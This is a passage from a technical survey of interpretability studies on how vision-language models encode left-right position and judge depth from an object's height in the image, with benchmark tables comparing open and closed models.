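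The half-grid shift is more informative. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-4B, more than half of the answers about same-side pairs stayed the same after the subject moved to the other half. If the models had followed the half-image rule, all of these answers would have changed. Confusion cannot easily explain this mismatch, because the same edit changed about nine in ten answers about opposite-side pairs.

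The gap would be slightly smaller if the models applied the rule imprecisely. On same-side pairs, the rule is right only when the subject is the outer object. The shift moves that object from near the edge to just past the midline, where a model with a rough sense of position could misjudge which half it is in. With evenly spread objects, this might lower the expected rate of changed answers from 90% to about 80%, still far above the observed 40%. These two models therefore seem to use the reference object in many of these scenes. The 40% of answers that did change may reflect damage to the image, some reliance on the subject's half, or both.

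For InternVL3-2B, by contrast, the shift changed 97% of answers about pairs that kept their order, which a comparison of positions cannot explain. Its two rates for the random shuffles are also closer to the half-image rule than to a comparison. The sample is small, since 97% corresponds to 30 of 31 same-side pairs, but this is still the most direct sign in these studies of a current model answering according to which half of the image the subject is in.

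### Position markers on object words

Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, traced position information through the language model. They ran a model on a photograph and on its mirror image with the same question, then copied some of the vectors from the second run into the first. Copying the vectors for the image tokens in early layers changed the answer, as did copying those for all the text tokens in later layers. Copying only the vectors for the object words changed the answer in a narrow band of middle layers. The vectors for words such as "dog" and "cat" therefore carry information about where those objects are, at least for part of the computation.

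To isolate that information, the researchers placed objects in each cell of a 4 by 4 grid. Let φ(*o*, *p*) be the vector at the word for object *o* when the object is in cell *p*. The *spatial ID* of the cell is

Δ(*p*) = average over objects of [φ(*o*, *p*) − average of φ(*o*, ·) over all cells]

The subtraction removes most of the vector's information about the object itself and leaves what depends on the object's position. In the relevant layers, the 16 IDs roughly form a grid, with the word "left" closer to the IDs from the left side. A linear formula could predict most of the variation in the IDs from the position codes, with an *R*² of at least 0.85 in all three models that the researchers checked. These *R*² values measure how well the formula fits the data used to create it, not new data.

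The researchers then removed the ID for one place and added the ID for the mirrored place while the model was answering questions about photographs. Across 11 models, this reversed a median of about 64% of answers, compared with 29.5% for random vectors of the same size. They scaled the IDs to five times the length of the word's vector, which may be why even random vectors reversed so many answers.

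#### One marker or two?

Spatial IDs would serve either strategy. In their simplified derivation, Kang and colleagues write the model's preference for "left" over "right" as

preference ≈ *u* · Δ(subject)

where *u* is the direction that separates the two words. The IDs average to zero over the grid, so if they form a regular grid, the preference changes sign at the midline. This formula is the half-image rule. A comparison would need the second object as well:

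preference ≈ *u* · [Δ(subject) − Δ(reference)]

Elsewhere in the paper, Kang and colleagues use the difference between two objects' IDs to study mistakes by LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaMA-3.2-11B. When these models answered wrongly, the difference tended to shift towards the wrong order. This is consistent with the models comparing the two IDs, but an error in the subject's ID alone would also shift the difference.

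Their experiment on distance is a better test of whether the model combines two positions. When the reference object was on the left, changing the subject's ID towards the right made "far" more likely. When the reference object was on the right, the same change made "near" more likely. The effect of the subject's stored position therefore depended on where the reference object was, as it must if the model combines them. The matching test for left and right would change only the reference object's ID, but Kang and colleagues do not report results for it.

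### Order signals across the image

A model could also store the order of objects directly, as "first", "second" and "third", without comparing coordinates later. Cui, Prakash and colleagues looked for such signals in five VLMs. They used images of three objects in a row or column and asked questions such as "What colour is the square to the left of the green one?"

They first took the vector at the last word of the question from one run and copied it into another run with different colours and a different direction. In a few late layers of Qwen2-VL-7B, this made the model name the colour at the corresponding place in the second image. If the answer in the first image was the third square, for example, the model named the colour of the third square in the second. In the layers after those, copying the vector made the model name the colour from the first image instead. The model therefore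 seems to work out which place in the row it needs before it looks up the colour there.

#### Position in the background

The researchers next trained probes to tell from an object's image tokens whether it was on the left, in the middle or on the right. When applied to the empty background above and below each object, the same probes indicated the same position as the object's, and these matching areas formed vertical strips. The strips affect the model's answer. Swapping only the tokens of the left and right squares did not reliably change the answer, but swapping the squares together with their strips did.

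To see what the language model does without this help, Cui, Prakash and colleagues replaced each square's tokens with those of a same-coloured square alone in the middle of an image, and took the background tokens from an empty image. Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy on coloured squares fell from 100% to 60%, where chance is 33%. The language model had built its own order signal on the squares' tokens in its middle layers, and the researchers regard this signal as a backup. Pixtral-12B was an exception, because its language model seemed to construct the order with little help from the encoder.

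#### Absolute and relative position

In most of these images, the reference object is the middle one, so if the row is centred, the half-image rule also finds the correct neighbour. The version with shifted rows is more useful because the last square of one row occupies the same spot as the first square of the other. A probe trained on both layouts could distinguish these two squares using the encoder's vectors. A probe trained on one layout did badly on the other, scoring at most 10% in Gemma-3-4B and 60% in Qwen2-VL-7B. The vectors therefore contain both the square's place in the image and its place in the row.

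Absolute position and order also both affected the answer. When the researchers swapped strips between shifted images, the models gave substantial probability to the colour expected from each. When only the language model's own signal was available, the answer followed the order almost exclusively.

These results fit a model that starts with absolute position codes and derives order from them, partly in the encoder. Given these results, the distance experiment, and the same-side results for two Qwen models, the most plausible account is that several VLMs compare stored absolute positions. Yamamoto and colleagues could trace this comparison in their small transformers using the attention gradient, but none of the four studies traces it in a large model. The absolute signal also remains available alongside the order, so a model can still use the half-image rule.

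### Why models with good position information still make mistakes

Cui, Yang and colleagues repeated every CV-Bench question with the subject and reference object swapped. The models gave the same relation both times for 64% to 93% of the questions they had originally got wrong.

These percentages do not show that the models ignored the reference object, because unrelated errors would produce similar ones. When a model answers the first question wrongly, the same word is the right answer to the exchanged question. If errors were independent, the model would therefore repeat the word as often as it answers correctly in general, which was between 72% and 90% of the time for these models. A more specific explanation for Qwen2.5-VL-3B is a tendency to give the answer it would give without seeing the objects. Its answer for a blank grey image matched 93.2% of its wrong left-right answers, compared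 with 62.5% of its right ones.

Some errors come from weak or wrong position information. Kang and colleagues inserted the correct spatial IDs into an early layer of LLaVA on artificial images, and its accuracy rose by 13.4%. Cui, Prakash and colleagues strengthened the position signal in all image tokens and corrected 54.5% of Qwen2-VL-2B's failures on COCO photographs, compared with 13.1% for random directions. The 54.5% is an upper limit because they chose the best strength for each question separately. When they instead used one strength chosen on other examples, the edit corrected 10 of 31 failures on left-right questions, and random directions corrected 5.

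Other errors seem to arise when the language model uses the encoder's information. SpatialLadder, a version of Qwen2.5-VL-3B with extra training on spatial tasks, is 8.0 points more accurate than the original on CV-Bench's relation questions. Cui, Yang and colleagues combined SpatialLadder's language model with the original encoder and gained 9.2 points over the original. SpatialLadder's encoder with the original language model was 4.1 points worse than the original. In this case, the original encoder already supplied enough information, and the improvement came from a language model that used it better.

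### Height and depth

Vertical relations depend less consistently on the position code. Mirroring the encoder's row code changed between 45.5% and 69.8% of the correct up-down answers on CV-Bench, well below the figures for left and right. A model has other clues to vertical relations, since objects often have a usual vertical arrangement and their appearance can show that one rests on another.

The row code also affects judgments of distance. An object higher in a photograph is often farther away, and Cui, Yang and colleagues tested whether models get this cue from the encoder's row code. They mirrored either the row code or the column code without changing the image, so the correct answers stayed the same. On 314 depth questions, mirroring the row code changed 43.9% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers, while mirroring the column code changed 19.7%.

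The result is clearer when answers are split by whether they originally followed the height cue. Mirroring the row code changed 51.0% of the answers that had followed the cue and 17.2% of those that had gone against it. Shuffling or shifting the rows gave the same pattern more weakly, with 24.1% and 10.3%. The model therefore needs an intact row code to use the cue, but mirroring did not specifically turn "higher means farther" into "higher means closer". The effect was weaker in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and the split did not reappear on EmbSpatial, a set of indoor photographs.

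Kang and colleagues found that spatial IDs which changed LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers about "above" and "below" also changed its answers about "front" and "behind". Their descriptions are inconsistent about whether "above" goes with "front" or with "behind".

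## Do vision-language models judge distance by height in the image?

Many vision-language models judge distance at least partly by height in the image. Farther objects usually appear higher in a photograph, and nearly every model tested does worse when the farther object is lower. Some small open models then score below chance, while the strongest recent models lose much less accuracy. CLEVR could not have revealed this, because the higher object in its scenes is almost always the farther one.

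### Why farther objects appear higher

Min, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Why Far Looks Up*, derive the cue from the geometry of a simple camera. Suppose the camera is at height *H* above flat ground and points horizontally. A point on the ground at distance *Z* then appears below the horizon by

*v* = *f* *H* / *Z*

where *f* is the focal length. If the camera is 1.5 metres above the floor, a mark on the floor 2 metres away appears 0.75 *f* below the horizon, and one 4 metres away appears 0.375 *f* below it, which is higher in the picture.

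This cue works only for objects on the same surface. For an object at height *h* above the ground, the distance below the horizon is *f* (*H* − *h*) / *Z*. A cup on a 1.2-metre shelf 2 metres away is only 0.15 *f* below the horizon, so it appears higher than the mark 4 metres away even though it is nearer. The cue reverses for objects above the camera, so ceiling lamps appear lower the farther away they are.

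CLEVR has no shelves or ceilings, and it defines "behind" using only distance along the ground in the camera's direction. As long as the camera does not tilt sideways, a ground point's height in the image depends only on how far it lies in that direction. Comparing the places where two objects touch the ground therefore gives CLEVR's "behind" exactly. Comparing their centres can fail only in close cases, such as a large object slightly in front of a small one. In the similar rendered scenes of *CueClash* (Dan, 2026), "lower means nearer" was right for all 480 statements about which object was closer, so those scenes, like CLEVR, could not test whether models used that rule.

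### How the cue differs from the half-image rule

For "behind", the half-image rule checks only whether the subject is in the top half of the image. The height cue compares the subject with the reference object, but by their heights in the image rather than their distances from the camera.

A model that judges distance by height in the image can pass the tests that expose the half-image rule. When two objects of similar size on the floor swap places, their heights swap too, and when both move up the picture together, the higher one stays higher. The model could therefore reach a paired consistency of 100% on such scenes without representing depth. Researchers need scenes in which the nearer object is higher in the image to detect this.

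### Sorting benchmark questions by height

Such scenes are uncommon in existing tests. Min and colleagues sorted the depth questions in EmbSpatial-Bench and in the 3D part of CV-Bench by comparing the vertical centres of the two objects. They set aside pairs whose centres differed by less than 5% of the image height.

| | EmbSpatial-Bench | CV-Bench-3D |
|---|---|---|
| Farther object is higher | 976 (80.9%) | 363 (60.5%) |
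| Farther object is lower | 129 (10.7%) | 65 (10.8%) |
| About the same height | 101 (8.4%) | 172 (28.7%) |

The rule "higher means farther" is right 88% of the time on EmbSpatial-Bench and 85% on CV-Bench-3D when objects clearly differ in height in the image. *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models* (Zou and Marttinen, 2026) found a weaker link in indoor photographs with depth measured by a sensor, where the lower object was nearer in 76.3% of pairs with a clear height difference. Size was a poorer guide, as the larger object was nearer in only 58.1% of pairs that clearly differed in size.

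Every model that Min and colleagues tested did worse when the farther object was lower in the image. The table shows some of the results. "+ 2M" marks versions that the researchers trained further on two million spatial examples. Guessing scores 25% on EmbSpatial-Bench, which has four options, and 50% on CV-Bench-3D.

| Model | EmbSpatial: farther is higher | EmbSpatial: farther is lower | CV-Bench-3D: farther is higher | CV-Bench-3D: farther is lower |
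|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 73.3% | 41.7% | 98.1% | 90.8% |
| RoboRefer-2B | 87.0% | 59.7% | 98.9% | 95.4% |
| Molmo-7B | 63.5% | 34.9% | 93.1% | 75.4% |
| Molmo-7B + 2M | 65.3% | 39.5% | 90.6% | 72.3% |
| NVILA-Lite-2B | 49.0% | 27.1% | 74.4% | 40.0% |
| NVILA-Lite-2B + 2M | 60.7% | 41.1% | 97.2% | 93.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 54.7% | 32.6% | 75.5% | 55.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B + 2M | 60.9% | 24.0% | 62.0% | 53.8% |

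Like CLEVR's filter, the method sorts questions by whether a shortcut gives the right answer. Min and colleagues also report how many questions are in each group and how models score on each, which Johnson and colleagues did not. Readers can therefore see, for example, that Qwen3-VL-235B's gap on CV-Bench-3D is based on only six errors among 65 questions.

The two methods also share the weakness of comparing different questions about different scenes. When a nearer object appears higher, it is often on a table or shelf, and such scenes may be harder for other reasons. A score below chance is stronger evidence that a model follows the height cue, because difficulty alone should push the score towards 50% on a question with two options, while following the cue pushes it towards zero. In the table, only the original NVILA-Lite-2B falls below chance in this way.

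### SpatialTunnel

Min and colleagues built SpatialTunnel to vary objects' height in the image without changing their distance from the camera. It is a set of rendered images of a square corridor 2 metres wide, viewed straight along its length. Each image has two objects at fixed distances, each on the floor, a wall or the ceiling. When both are on the floor, the farther one appears higher, as in most photographs, but when both are on the ceiling, it appears lower.

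Each object can take 16 positions around the corridor, which gives 16 × 16 = 256 combinations. The researchers rendered each combination 12 times with random shapes, colours, sizes and lighting, giving 3,072 images. For each image, they asked four questions, using either "closer" or "farther" and naming the objects in either order. The correct answer to two of the four is "yes", so a model that always answers "yes" scores 50%.

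The main score is the average probability that a model gives to the right answer when it chooses between "yes" and "no". These probabilities were not available for closed models, so the researchers also scored final answers.

| Model | Probability score: farther is higher | Probability score: farther is lower | Final answers: farther is higher | Final answers: farther is lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
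| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.776 | 0.360 | 65.3% | 34.2% |
| Molmo-7B | 0.565 | 0.487 | 71.8% | 43.4% |
| NVILA-Lite-2B | 0.504 | 0.471 | 51.0% | 41.9% |
| NVILA-Lite-2B + 2M | 0.875 | 0.749 | 99.8% | 95.5% |
| RoboRefer-2B | 0.816 | 0.770 | 95.6% | 87.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.948 | 0.880 | 95.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-5.2, default | – | – | 67.3% | 55.2% |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | – | – | 98.0% | 92.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 90.5% | 93.3% |

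Of the models tested, Qwen2.5-VL-3B most clearly judges distance by height in the image. Its score falls well below 0.5 when the farther object is lower, even though the distances have not changed. It does not rely on height alone, since that would give a score of 1 when the farther object is higher and 0 when it is lower. Height matters little for the models at the bottom of the table once they reason before answering or are strong enough, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly better when the farther object was lower.

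A small gap is a good sign only if the model can judge depth. The original NVILA-Lite-2B has a small gap on the probability score because it is close to guessing in both groups. Liu, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2026), in *Disentangling Pictorial Cue Understanding from Language Bias in VLMs*, found that many other models are also close to guessing. They rendered rows of similar objects with one nearer or farther than the rest, and allowed only one or two depth cues per image. Twelve models, most of them older, scored between 47% and 56%, no better than chance, although they did somewhat better when the cues included height or relative size.

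### The mixed effect of spatial training

Min and colleagues trained three small models on 80,000 to two million questions from five spatial datasets. They write in their abstract that the bias grows with more data, but the results differ by model and test.

NVILA-Lite-2B improved the most. With 80,000 examples, its gap on EmbSpatial-Bench almost doubled, from 21.9 to 42.2 points, and with two million it shrank to 19.6. On CV-Bench-3D, the gap fell from 34.4 to 3.4 points while accuracy rose in both groups. With two million examples, Molmo-7B's gaps were almost the same as the original model's. Qwen2.5-VL-3B's gap on EmbSpatial-Bench grew from 22.1 to 36.9 points. Its gap on CV-Bench-3D narrowed to 2.7 points with 800,000 examples, but only because its accuracy on the ordinary cases dropped from 75.5% to 61.2%.

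RoboRefer-2B is a robotics model with the same base as NVILA-Lite-2B. It was trained on more than 20 million examples, some with depth measurements. Its gaps on CV-Bench-3D and SpatialTunnel are nearly closed and among the smallest, but it still loses 27.3 points on EmbSpatial-Bench.

Training can also strengthen a different shortcut, judging distance by an object's size. In another version of SpatialTunnel, the researchers enlarged the farther object and shrank the nearer one. This lowered the original Molmo-7B's score from 0.609 to 0.553, and lowered the score of the version trained on two million examples from 0.888 to 0.643. The trained model still scored higher than the original at every size, but it depended more on size.

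### Is height mixed up with distance inside the model?

Min and colleagues also looked for a link between height and distance in the models' internal vectors. They asked each question twice with the two objects swapped, such as "Is A above or below B?" and "Is B above or below A?", and subtracted the vector at the end of one question from the vector at the end of the other. They averaged these differences over many images to get a direction for each answer, such as "above" or "far".

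If a model kept height and distance apart, the direction for "far" would be unrelated to the one for "above". The researchers measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. "Above" and "far" had a similarity of roughly 0.1 to 0.65, as did "below" and "close", while left and right were almost unrelated to either. An index combines the four possible pairings:

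¼ [cos(above, far) + cos(below, close) − cos(above, close) − cos(below, far)]

The index is zero when height and distance are independent. It was 0.539 for NVILA-Lite-2B, 0.550 after training on two million examples, and 0.362 for RoboRefer-2B.

These values are hard to interpret on their own because they come from EmbSpatial-Bench, where farther objects are usually higher in the image, so even a model that registered height and distance separately could show some overlap. The index also predicts mistakes poorly. The original Molmo-7B has the lowest value in the study, 0.279, but a larger gap on EmbSpatial-Bench than the original NVILA-Lite-2B. The consistency of a model's direction for distance across SpatialTunnel images was a better predictor. It correlated with accuracy on photographs in which the cue was wrong, at 0.76 and 0.80 on the two benchmarks.

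Zou and Marttinen tested more directly whether models represent the correct depth order but fail to use it. They rendered pairs of objects in a room and set each object's distance, apparent size and height in the image independently. They then trained a probe on scenes in which neither size nor height revealed which object was nearer. The probe predicted the nearer object from the difference between the two objects' vectors.

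Qwen3-VL-8B answered 94.4% correctly when height and size both agreed with distance, but only 42.8% when the nearer object was higher and the sizes matched. The probe found the right order in 99.0% of those harder scenes. LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B fell from 98.6% to 7.4%, close to the score it would get by always following the height cue. The losses were smaller on photographs, where Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 89.2% to 75.0%.

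The researchers then pushed the two objects' vectors further apart along the probe's direction, keeping the order the probe had found. This raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on the rendered conflicts from 42.8% to 71.4%, while random directions had no such effect. The model therefore had usable depth information that it had not fully used in its answers. The same edit helped InternVL3-38B much less, raising its accuracy from 24.2% to 32.2%, and made Gemma-4 slightly worse on photographs. Cui, Yang and colleagues had traced part of the height cue's influence in Qwen2.5-VL-7B to the vision encoder's row code.

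### Answers with and without the image

*Decodable Is Not Grounded* (Liao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models use the image at all. It replaced each image with a grey blank of the same size, in questions about where one object is relative to another from the camera's viewpoint. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B with two options per question.

| Direction | Questions | With the image | With a grey blank |
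|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right | 518 | 82.4% | 49.4% |
| Above or below | 376 | 58.5% | 59.6% |
| Front or back | 153 | 31.4% | 45.1% |

The model needs the image to judge left and right, but it does just as well without one on above and below. It got about 99% of the "above" cases right but only 40% of the "below" cases, so it mostly answers "above". Yet a probe could predict the correct vertical answer from the model's vectors 94% of the time, more often than for the other two directions. Object names may account for some of this, since a lamp is more likely to be above a table than below it. Thirteen other models gave broadly similar results, apart from one small model that was near chance even on left and right.

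The front-back result is odd because the image makes the model do worse than guessing. The height cue doesn't easily explain this, since it gives the right order in most photographs. Liao and colleagues suspect that the model and the benchmark use different conventions. "In front" can mean nearer to the viewer or further ahead of the viewer, and a model that judges depth correctly would score below 50% if the benchmark used the other meaning. In the InternVL3 family, scores fell from 38% to 31% to 28% as the models got larger, which fits this explanation. So does Qwen2.5-VL-7B's success on two other benchmarks, where it used the image correctly to judge front and behind or which object was closer. In a separate run, asking about "closer" and "farther" instead raised its accuracy only from 28.1% to 32.7%, but its answers were still scored against the benchmark's front and back labels.

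Testing a model with a blank image shows whether its answers depend on the picture, but not which feature of the picture it uses. A model that followed the height cue and one that judged depth properly would both drop to chance on a blank image.

### Newer closed models

Dan sorted CV-Bench's 600 depth questions by which object's bottom edge was lower in the picture and tested three closed models at low reasoning effort.

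| Model | Lower object is nearer (512) | Lower object is farther (88) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.6% | 89.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 97.7% | 79.5% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 98.8% | 77.3% |

These models are far from following the cue strictly, but most of their mistakes are on the photographs where it misleads. Dan did not adjust for difficulty, so the gaps are an upper limit on the cue's influence. The type of photograph also seems to matter, because all three models did worst on the 24 photographs where height misled but size did not, and better on the 64 where both misled. A model that simply added the two cues would do worse on the 64.

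Dan also rendered a few scenes with objects on pedestals and stacks. In 16 questions the nearer object was the higher one, and the three models answered 16, 16 and 15 of them correctly, though this is a small sample. In these scenes it is easy to see what each object is standing on, and the errors on photographs may come from scenes where that is harder to see.
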